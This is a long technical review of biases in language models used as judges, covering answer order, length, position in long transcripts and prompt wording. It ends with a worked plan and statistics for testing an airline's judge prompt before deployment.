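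When a judge's runs disagree, the rule for settling the verdict should not favour one outcome. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a judge that ran twice on each episode and passed it if either run did. Only about 2 percent of episodes had split verdicts, so the rule changed little. But the study mainly found that the judge passed too many failures, and this rule added to them.

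### What both orders gain and cost

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias, with five judges from four model families. One test used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions with human verdicts. The other used 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions. These are the results for four of the strategies, as the percentage of verdicts that matched the answer key:

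| Test | Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders, reasoning and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
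| LLMBar | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| LLMBar | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| LLMBar | GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| LLMBar | Llama-3.3-70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| LLMBar | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, judging both orders raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Combining this with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric produced larger gains for three of the judges. Only three gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons: Claude Sonnet 4's with reasoning and with the combined strategy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's with the combined strategy.

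On LLMBar, judging both orders lowered every judge's score by 1.5 to 11.1 points, largely because of how ties were scored. When the two verdicts disagreed, the strategy returned a tie, which LLMBar counts as wrong, whereas a single verdict would have been right about half the time. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points therefore corresponds to ties on roughly 22 percent of pairs. On the other 78 percent, it would have been right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the plain prompt on all pairs. Because of the lower scores, Soumik advises against judging both orders when one answer is clearly better, but it may be worthwhile for a company that can send ties to a person.

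Soumik also calls order bias negligible in current models, because no judge had a signed bias score above 0.04. That test used identical answers and allowed ties. On MT-Bench, where the answers differed, Claude Sonnet 4's final verdict was a tie on 32.8 percent of pairs when it judged both orders. It may have called some of these pairs a tie both times, but so many ties are hard to reconcile with verdicts that don't depend on order. The combined strategy cut the share to 12.5 percent, so a more careful prompt seems to make the verdicts more consistent.

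### Preference for longer answers

Judging each pair of answers in both orders can't correct a preference for longer answers, because the judge will pick the longer one each time. To detect this preference, a tester needs pairs in which the longer answer isn't better.

Soumik made 50 pairs of answers by padding each original with filler to about 2.8 times its length, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama-3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Soumik reads GPT-4o as neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but with 50 pairs the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so neither score differs clearly from zero. In a second set of 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer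 one. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time, so they could evidently recognise when the extra length was useful.

In a harsher test, JudgeBiasBench used a language model to rewrite 291 pairs of answers so that the better answer was shorter and the worse one longer. The share of previously correct verdicts that became wrong was 11.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13.0 for Kimi-K2, 22.5 for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5 for o4-mini and 66.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models ranked differently when the answers swapped places, with o4-mini much steadier than Kimi-K2.

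Length can also make an answer seem thorough. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

Padding doesn't always raise an answer's score. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system that was unaffected by meaningless padding and generally gave lower scores to answers with duplicated text. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses duplication as a test, because an answer that repeats its own sentences is longer and plainly worse. Testing only with meaningless or duplicated text could miss a preference for filler that reads well.

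Researchers can also adjust scores for length afterwards. *NoeVera* fitted a model of this form to each system's scores:

score = *a* + *b* × log(answer length) + task effect

The project then compared the systems at a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and left the ranking the same, so length couldn't explain the differences between the systems. When length has a larger effect, the adjustment can remove differences that the judge was right to reward, because longer answers may score higher for containing more correct information.

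### Scoring one answer at a time

Pointwise judging avoids order bias between candidates. It takes about as much computation as pairwise judging in both orders, because the airline's judge would read the transcript twice either way.

A preference for length can remain even when a model scores each answer separately. Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models, which are trained to give a single answer a numerical score. They compared the scores for each rewritten pair and found that each model switched between 12.5 and 38.2 percent of its correct verdicts to the longer answer. Many of the pairwise judges switched at similar rates, but the two groups also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring format. *MMReview* (2025) found that models reviewing scientific papers gave longer papers higher scores, while human reviewers' scores didn't follow this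 pattern.

The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging also depends on how close the answers are. A slight preference for longer text can decide a close pairwise comparison, but it may be too small to move a pointwise score from 3 to 4. A pointwise judge may also miss real differences, giving both replies a 4 when a direct comparison would have shown that one gets the refund wrong. Pointwise scores are also subject to position bias, as Xu and colleagues found that judges prefer certain places in the list of scores.

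### When the material is long

A judge often needs the source material, even when it is long. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared a judge that saw only a claim with one that also saw the source document, on 100 claims from each of eleven benchmarks. Including the document improved the results on all eleven, so leaving it out is not a good way to avoid the problems of long input.

Some software leaves part of it out anyway. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the program that prepared transcripts for the judge kept only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words. It would cut more than nine-tenths of the airline's 30,000-word transcript, including the voucher exchange halfway through. The resulting errors would look like a lost-in-the-middle effect, but switching models could not fix them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases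 in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of code were less accurate on items that had to be cut to fit the context window. Long items may be harder in other ways, so the cutting may not explain the whole difference.

A judge that receives the whole text may still miss what is in the middle. But nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a judge scores transcripts of several lengths with the decisive passage placed at different positions. The closest studies compare different texts, so other things vary along with length and position.

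Chen and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into four equal groups by the length of the texts being judged, then measured the accuracy of four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) on each group. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on three datasets, one of research reports, one of scientific surveys and one in which the judge checks the final answer of a long piece of reasoning. On a second set of research reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall on creative writing, where some judges did better with longer texts, and it showed no clear pattern on medical reviews. If length were the main difficulty, accuracy should have fallen more consistently.

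The judges did poorly. Their average accuracy was 56.4 percent, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 67.4 percent, on a test where guessing between two texts would give 50. Accuracy was low partly because prompts with long texts, reference answers and rubrics sometimes exceeded the context window, and Chen and colleagues counted those cases as wrong. Reference answers raised average accuracy from 53.3 to 58.7 percent, but adding a rubric as well brought no further gain.

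The study closest to a position test is about finding errors rather than giving verdicts. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, put errors into 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, and asked models to find them. An appendix divides the documents into a beginning, middle and end. The scores for five of the nine models were:

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
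|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, not thinking | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |

Six of the nine models scored lowest in the middle, and the paper compares this to primacy and recency in human memory. But the researchers didn't test the same error in different positions, so the scores may be lower there because the middle of a prospectus contains more tables or harder kinds of error than its first pages. The scores are also so low that many of the gaps could be due to chance, although the ten-point gap for Qwen3-14B with thinking is probably too large for that.

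The study's comparison of short and long documents also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the documents differ in content and in the errors they contain. The best F1 score, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 59.7 percent on industry research reports, one of the shortest document types, and 9.5 percent on bond prospectuses, one of the longest. When He and colleagues split the documents into short pieces, the best average F1 score was 28.9 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for whole documents. Many of the errors were contradictions between distant passages, which a model can't detect if it sees only one of them. A judge that reads a transcript in pieces could miss a later correction in the same way.

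The evidence for a lost-in-the-middle effect in judges is therefore indirect and comes from question answering. The inference is fairly strong for the airline's case, because the judge has to find one exchange among many similar ones, a task on which newer models still showed large position effects. It is weaker for verdicts on tone or overall quality, which are based on the whole text and may not depend on any one passage.

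## Judges: wording and layout of the prompt

A judge that finds the voucher message and chooses the same reply in either order might still change its verdict when the airline rewords the instructions, lists the scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, or puts the headings in capitals.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much such details matter in ordinary tasks. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and wrote a grammar of plausible formats for them. In a format such as "Passage: … Answer: …", the grammar can change the separator after each label, the spacing between the parts, the capitalization and the numbering of any options, but not the words. For each task, the researchers drew ten formats at random and subtracted the model's lowest accuracy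 from its highest.

The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and for Llama-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. Larger models, instruction tuning and more worked examples in the prompt didn't remove the problem. Chance inflates this gap, as it does the position spread, but would typically add only about 2 points with ten formats and about 1,000 questions.

In a separate experiment, Sclar and colleagues changed one detail of the prompt at a time. In a task that involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent. In another task, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61 to 71 percent. No format was best for every model. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another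 format 14 percent of the time.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Guessing at random among four types would give about 25 percent, so a score of 4 percent is suspicious. A model could score that low by giving nearly every passage the rarest label, which has little to do with how well it understands the passages.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Some scoring programs look for an answer in one exact form and mark anything else wrong. Others compare the probabilities of the option labels and ignore what the model would actually write. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when they scored it by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28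 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the written answers with the answer key instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by more than about 2.5 points, so the range is probably 1.7.)

Good scoring doesn't require a judge, though. On a maths benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. Scoring also mattered in Sclar and colleagues' data. When an output had to begin with the expected answer, 24 percent of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, but 11 percent did when they took the most probable valid option as the answer.

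The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* shows the limits of this explanation. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73 percent of the questions, but on the other 27 percent, correctness depended on the template even with people scoring. The models always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain much of this. The average barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

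Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o models. Writing "Please" instead of "I order" raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but these differences were not visible in the averages.

The reply is therefore convincing for benchmark averages but not for single answers. Hua and colleagues also gave their judge the correct answer, so it only had to check whether the two matched. A second judge model gave nearly the same results, but they didn't test rewordings of the judge's own prompt.

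### Two wordings of one request

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did test them. They took 880 items from existing collections with human labels and used 25 judges, none of them from OpenAI. There were four tasks:

- Factuality: decide whether a statement is correct.
- Coherence: rate a summary from 1 to 5.
- Relevance: choose the passage that better answers a query.
- Preference: choose the better of two responses.

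The researchers wrote five instructions for each task and used two of them for each item. One pair for factuality was:

- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

A program checked that both instructions in a pair asked for the same set of answers, that "yes" meant the same thing in both, that they used the vocabulary of their own task and that they weren't almost identical. The check on the meaning of "yes" was added because of a flaw in an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn. One instruction in that version asked whether a text contained errors, so a judge that answered correctly had to say "no" to one wording and "yes" to the other, and the scoring counted this as inconsistency.

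No person or independent model rated whether the final pairs mean the same thing, but there are only 40 pairs, so a reader can check them. Most look equivalent, but a judge could reasonably give style more weight when asked for the "stronger" response than when asked for the one "of higher quality".

Each judge saw each item twice with each wording. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which the two wordings led to the same verdict. To allow for random variation, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts:

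ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − agreement on a repeat

This value with its sign reversed is the flip rate that rewording adds. The first four numeric columns below show it in percentage points for some of the judges. The last column shows the share of coherence ratings that changed when the prompt stayed the same.

| Judge | Factuality | Relevance | Preference | Coherence | Coherence, same prompt repeated |
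|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Mistral Medium | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 20.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 27.2 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.9 | 2.2 | 25.8 |

The last two rows show why the repeat matters. Llama-3.1-8B never changed a coherence rating on a repeat, so the wording accounts for all of its 33 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed 28 percent of its ratings after rewording, but it also changed 26 percent when the prompt was repeated unchanged. This happened at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. In practice, the systems that run large models can still produce different outputs.

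If a judge often disagrees with itself even on the same prompt, rewording can add little disagreement, so a small difference doesn't prove that the judge is stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time. In the remaining results, rewording added an average of 18.1 points of disagreement on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the effects on coherence and factuality clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they consider meaningful.

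Coherence was the least stable task largely because it had five possible answers. Merging ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" reduced the effect from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the ratings that changed had moved by one point on the rating scale. Stability did not consistently improve with model size across the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The surrounding software also affects the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8 percent of its coherence ratings when the researchers called it directly, but only 68.4 percent inside an agent program that sent items in batches of 50. The measured effect of wording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. Agreement across wordings also fell, from 79 to 56 percent, so the smaller effect doesn't mean the judge had become steadier.

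Rigid scoring can also distort tests of judges. On relevance, the scoring program couldn't read 33 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in one run and 12 percent in the other. Two of the five relevance instructions didn't strictly require a single letter. Unreadable answers counted as changed verdicts, so this result reflects the output format more than the model's judgement, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't treat it as evidence about wording.

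### The order and direction of the scores

With a five-point scale, the airline also has to decide what order to list the scores in and which end is best.

Xu and colleagues rotated the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each of the five positions 20 percent of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31 percent of the time and the one listed first 12 percent of the time. An instruction to ignore the order made almost no difference. Writing the scores as prose instead of a list made the preference about a fifth stronger on average. Adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale weakened it by a third.

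When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion shifted by 0.8 points on a five-point scale depending on where that criterion came in the list. The judge writes its scores one after another, so earlier scores can influence later ones.

These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt, once using a fixed order of scores and once using an average over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since a fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores and averaging can separate tied answers.

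Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale itself. They kept every description but made 1 the best score instead of 5, then converted the results back. Like *JudgeSense*, they compared the agreement with what the judge achieved on a plain repeat. For summaries, in percent:

| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score after reversal | Difference |
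|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1 | 65.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7 | 80.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 77.9 | 2.7 |

The reversal itself affected Gemma-4-31B four times as much as GPT-5.4, but the two look equally robust after it because GPT-5.4's scores were already less repeatable. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the difference was more than 2 points in 30 of 35 cases.

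For six of the seven judges, the effect on summaries was smallest when the criterion was whether the summary matched its source, and larger for coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, showed its largest effect on matching the source. The airline's rubric asks for correctness and clarity, and its clarity scores are probably affected more than its correctness scores.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing scores from high to low or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and adding a reference answer that deserves full marks where possible. But one fixed order is unlikely to suit every judge, because Xu and colleagues found that some judges favour the start of the list and others the end. Averaging over several orders doesn't require knowing which end a judge favours. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two thirds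 of the improvement that ten orders gave. Running the same order ten times gave only 8 percent of the ten-order improvement, because the judge mostly gave the same scores each time.

Kim and colleagues similarly averaged each judge's scores over both directions of the scale. Agreement with the benchmark labels rose in 17 of 21 cases, by at most 3.3 points. Part of the gain may again come from breaking ties.

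### A judge can be stable and wrong

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be inaccurate. A judge that always picks the longer reply would choose the same one even if its instructions were reworded 20 times and the capitals changed, so its flip rate would be zero. But if the longer reply is the right one in 50 of 100 pairs, the judge is right half the time, the same as chance. A judge that flips on 10 of those pairs but is right on 85 percent of its verdicts would be far more useful.

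Such consistent mistakes can be common. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' coherence ratings on only 45 percent of summaries, though this was more than any other judge. It gave the same rating under both wordings on 83 percent. On at least 38 percent of summaries, then, it gave the same rating twice and the experts gave a different one. Only exact matches counted, so many of these ratings may have been off by just one point.

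### From stability to better decisions

Stability isn't accuracy, which raises the question of when a more stable judge makes better decisions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) first separates the kinds of instability. Two judges might each choose answer A half the time overall. One is equally likely to choose A or B under every wording, while the other always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the other half. Only the second judge's choices depend on the wording. The title's "second-order response law" is the way a judge's verdict probabilities vary from one wording to another.

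Feng and colleagues ran every wording with both orders of the answers, several times each. They then split the total disagreement, which is the chance that two verdicts on the same item differ when each comes from a randomly drawn wording and order:

total = prompt part + order part + interaction part + call part

The prompt part measures how far the verdict probabilities for each wording lie from the overall average. The order part does the same for the two orders. The interaction part measures how much the effect of order depends on the wording, and the call part measures the disagreement between runs of an identical prompt. The total of 0.5 is all in the call part for the first judge above and all in the prompt part for the second.

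With only a few runs per wording, chance makes the wordings look more different than they are. The average error in the prompt part is

(*K* − 1) / (2*KR*) × call part

where *K* is the number of wordings and *R* the number of runs for each wording and order. In the main experiment, with 48 wordings and four runs, this error made up almost four fifths of the uncorrected estimate for Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 1.

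That experiment used 40 pairs of answers and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. The results for Qwen3.6-27B were:

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call part | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Prompt part, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Prompt part, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order part | 0.055 | 0.178 |

At temperature 0, the judge almost always gave the same verdict when it saw the same prompt again, but its verdicts depended nearly five times as much on the prompt's wording as they did at a higher temperature. The measured effect of wording, before correcting for noise, didn't change because the noise fell by as much as the real effect rose. Gemma4-31B changed in the same direction by a smaller amount, and both results held on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings.

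Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but they can still change with the wording of the prompt. For example, a judge may lean slightly towards A under one wording and slightly towards B under another. At temperature 1, it gives a mixture of verdicts under both wordings. At temperature 0, it always chooses A under the first and B under the second.

To see what this does to decisions, Feng and colleagues combined four verdicts per item, from two wordings in both orders. If *V* is the set of vote shares, *p* their long-run average and *y* the right answer, with full weight on the correct option, then

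average of ‖*V* − *y*‖² = average of ‖*V* − *p*‖² + ‖*p* − *y*‖²

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is how much the votes scatter, and the second is how far the judge's average verdict is from the truth. More stability reduces the first term but not the second, so it doesn't correct a judge that always prefers longer answers.

For Qwen, lowering the temperature cut the total error from 0.485 to 0.341 but didn't clearly improve accuracy. When 2–2 ties counted as no decision, accuracy changed by −1.9 points (interval −14.4 to 10.7). When a coin flip decided them, it rose by 8.0 points (interval −0.9 to 16.8), though a later pooled analysis of 240 items put the gain under the coin-flip rule at 2.9 points. The two rules gave different results because the share of 2–2 ties rose from 19 to 39 percent. Almost all the ties at temperature 0 came from order bias, with the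 judge choosing whichever answer came first.

The error can fall while decisions get worse. For example, a judge that picks the right answer 60 percent of the time in either order gets at least three of four votes right 47.5 percent of the time. A second judge also averages 60 percent, but it is right every time in one order and 20 percent of the time in the other. Its votes vary less, so its total error is lower. With two votes in each order, however, it gets a correct majority only if at least one vote in the bad order is right, which has a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8²). If a coin flip settles ties, the second judge is more accurate, at 68 percent against 65.

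The value of a steadier judge therefore depends on what happens to undecided cases. At temperature 0, the share of items that Qwen decided wrongly was 12.8 percentage points lower when ties counted as undecided. That would help an airline that can cheaply send ties to a person, but one that needs a verdict on every pair would have to look at the result with ties settled by coin toss.

### Added examples and added length

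Rewriting a prompt often changes its length, which can affect accuracy by itself. Twelve of Feng and colleagues' 48 wordings contained the same five sentences in different orders, so their length was practically constant. The corrected prompt part still rose within this group when the temperature fell, by about as much as in the other groups. Reversing a score scale also adds no text. Wording and layout can evidently change verdicts even when length barely changes.

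The effect of worked examples is harder to interpret because they add a lot of text. In an exploratory comparison on 152 items, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen prompts with examples instead of simple paraphrases. The prompt part fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but the order part rose from 0.098 to 0.167. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points when ties counted as undecided and by 1.9 points when a coin flip decided them, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The comparison can't show whether the content of the examples or their length caused these changes. Testing a third prompt, with unrelated text of the same length in place of the examples, would help to separate the two.

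New headings would add perhaps a dozen tokens to the airline's prompt of more than 40,000, too few for length to matter. Three worked examples with full transcripts would add about 120,000 tokens. A change in verdicts after that addition could easily be a length effect, since Du and colleagues saw small models lose accuracy when fewer than 4,000 blank tokens were added.

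## How to test a judge's prompt before deployment

The airline can't determine from published results whether its judge will work, because the effects of position, length and wording vary with the model, the template and the material. It has to test its own prompt on its own conversations.

The international guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample and to check it for bias, but it sets out no procedure for testing order, length or position. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards institute NIST opened for comment in January 2026. In Singapore, the AI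 Verify Foundation (2025) concluded from a pilot with companies that judges are necessary but need careful design and calibration by people. The pilot also contributed to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary government guidelines.

### Collecting 300 labelled cases

Each test case needs a real support conversation at its full length, two draft replies and a trusted human judgment of which reply is better under the rubric. The airline should take 300 cases from 300 different customers, because the judge will tend to get two cases from the same conversation right or wrong together. The sample should include the longest conversations and every language the judge will read.

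Labelling takes the most time. At 250 words a minute, a person needs two hours to read a 30,000-word transcript, so reading all 300 once takes 600 hours. The airline can reduce this by choosing cases in which the right answer later became clear, such as a refund that went to the wrong place and led to a complaint. It can use the same label for every version of a case, since the changes should not affect which reply is better.

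*Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, advises that thirty labels from a domain expert are far better than 300 from non-experts. That is sensible advice for drafting a rubric and finding gross errors, but thirty cases are too few to reveal a five-point loss in accuracy. If a judge gets 27 of 30 right, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy runs from about 74 to 97 percent. The airline therefore needs expert labels on a larger set of cases. Two experts should label each case separately and then discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree, the case may not have a single right answer, and counting either verdict as an error would be misleading.

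The cases used to write the prompt can't also be used for the final test. The International Network calls reusing them one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. With 300 cases, that would leave only 60 to 90 for the final test. The Network adds that the number of items in a set usually matters more than its percentage of the total, so the airline would do better to keep all 300 for the final test and write the prompt using another 50 to 100.

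### Making the versions

The airline can vary four features of each case:

- Length: about 4,000, 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.
- Place of the evidence: near the start, in the middle or near the end of the transcript.
- Order of the replies: the original order or the reverse.
- Template: five wordings or layouts that ask for the same thing.

The short version keeps the decisive exchange and anything else the rubric requires. The long version adds correspondence about similar bookings, including vouchers for other flights, because unrelated padding would make the test too easy. The added messages should stay in their original order, since Chroma found that models did better with shuffled text. Someone has to check that the right answer stays the same after the text is added and the evidence is moved. A case that fails this check at any of the three positions should be excluded from the comparison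 at all three.

In the original order, the better reply should come first in half of the cases. Reversing every case then shows each pair both ways. The airline should compare accuracy with the better reply first and second across both runs, because the average for each run would hide a steady preference for one position. (If the judge scores one reply at a time, the order of the scores in the rubric can take the place of the order of the replies.)

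Testing every combination takes 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 conditions, or 27,000 calls and about 1.1 billion transcript tokens at these lengths. Changing one feature at a time takes a baseline and nine other conditions, or 3,000 calls and about 120 million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, the full set would cost about $2,200 and the smaller one about $240, not counting the judge's output. Both are cheap compared with 600 hours of labelling, but an expensive model that writes long reasoning could make the full set impractical.

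The smaller design misses interactions. A tester who varied length only with the evidence at the start would have missed the loss that Ma and colleagues found when the evidence was in the middle. The airline should therefore also test the combination it suspects is worst. This might be the longest transcript with the evidence in the middle, the better reply in the position the judge tends not to choose, and the weakest template. It should choose this combination using the drafting cases, because picking the worst result from the final test would exaggerate the loss.

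Another design spreads the same 3,000 calls over all 90 combinations, with ten randomly assigned to each case. Each combination then gets only about 33 calls, but each pairing of a length with a place gets about 333. The airline would analyse the results with a model such as

log odds of a correct verdict = case + length + place + order + template + (length × place)

The first term allows for hard and easy cases, and the last one captures the interaction. NIST applied similar statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian version that assesses the judge and answers the evaluator's main question in the same analysis. This design uses the calls efficiently, but it is harder to check by hand and depends on the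 statistical model including the interactions that matter.

### Repeats and untouched transcripts

The airline also has to run the baseline a second time without changing anything, to see how many verdicts flip by chance. It needs this run even at temperature 0 because, as the International Network notes, the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

A good way to check a correction for chance is to label identical prompts as different wordings, as Feng and colleagues did, so that the true effect of wording is zero. With two calls for each prompt and order, their measure of the effect was 0.041 before the correction and −0.005 after it. The same correction reversed a comparison between two judges. Qwen3.6 had seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3, at 0.025 against 0.019, but the corrected values were 0.005 and 0.018. A company that used the uncorrected values to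 pick the less sensitive judge would have chosen Gemma-3, which depended more on wording.

One more run should use the unaltered transcripts, because moving and padding text makes it slightly artificial. This run, the repeat and the suspected worst combination bring the smaller plan to 13 runs, 3,900 calls and about 170 million tokens.

The airline should start by reading the complete inputs and outputs for a handful of cases. This would catch a program that cuts the middle out of long transcripts before it spoils thousands of calls. The International Network recommends keeping the judge's full logs, along with the model version, provider, prompt template and settings. Without them, a later tester can't tell why a result changed.

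### Reading the results

Suppose the judge gives these results on the short and long versions of the same 300 cases:

| | Long version right | Long version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short version right | 250 | 25 |
| Short version wrong | 10 | 15 |

Accuracy falls from 91.7 to 86.7 percent. The 265 cases with the same result in both versions tell us nothing about the direction of the change, so the evidence comes from the other 35. With *b* cases wrong only in the long version, *c* wrong only in the short one and *n* cases in total,

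loss of accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 15/300 = 5 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 1.95 points

The 95 percent interval for the loss is about 1.2 to 8.8 points. McNemar's test estimates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if errors were equally likely in either version. Its statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 6.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The exact form of the test gives 0.017. If the airline treated the two runs as separate samples of 300, the interval would run from almost zero to 10 points.

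In a two-way choice, the verdict flipped on exactly those 35 cases, so the flip rate is 11.7 percent. A judge that got 18 cases wrong only in the long version and 17 wrong only in the short one would have the same flip rate but lose just 0.3 points of accuracy.

Flip rates have a margin of error too. If 24 of 300 verdicts change, the rate is 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 11 percent, so the true rate could still be above 10 percent.

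Nine changed conditions give nine comparisons with the baseline. If the changes had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 in 37 percent of such tests. A strict correction divides the threshold by nine, so a p-value of 0.01 would no longer pass. The airline should name the two or three comparisons it cares about most before it runs the test, correct for those, and check any other surprising results on new cases.

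The number of cases also limits how small a loss the test can reliably detect. If the true loss is 5 points and about 12 percent of verdicts flip, a test with 300 cases has roughly a 72 percent chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 360 cases. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point loss takes about 2,300 cases, so finding no significant loss with 300 cases is weak evidence that there is none.

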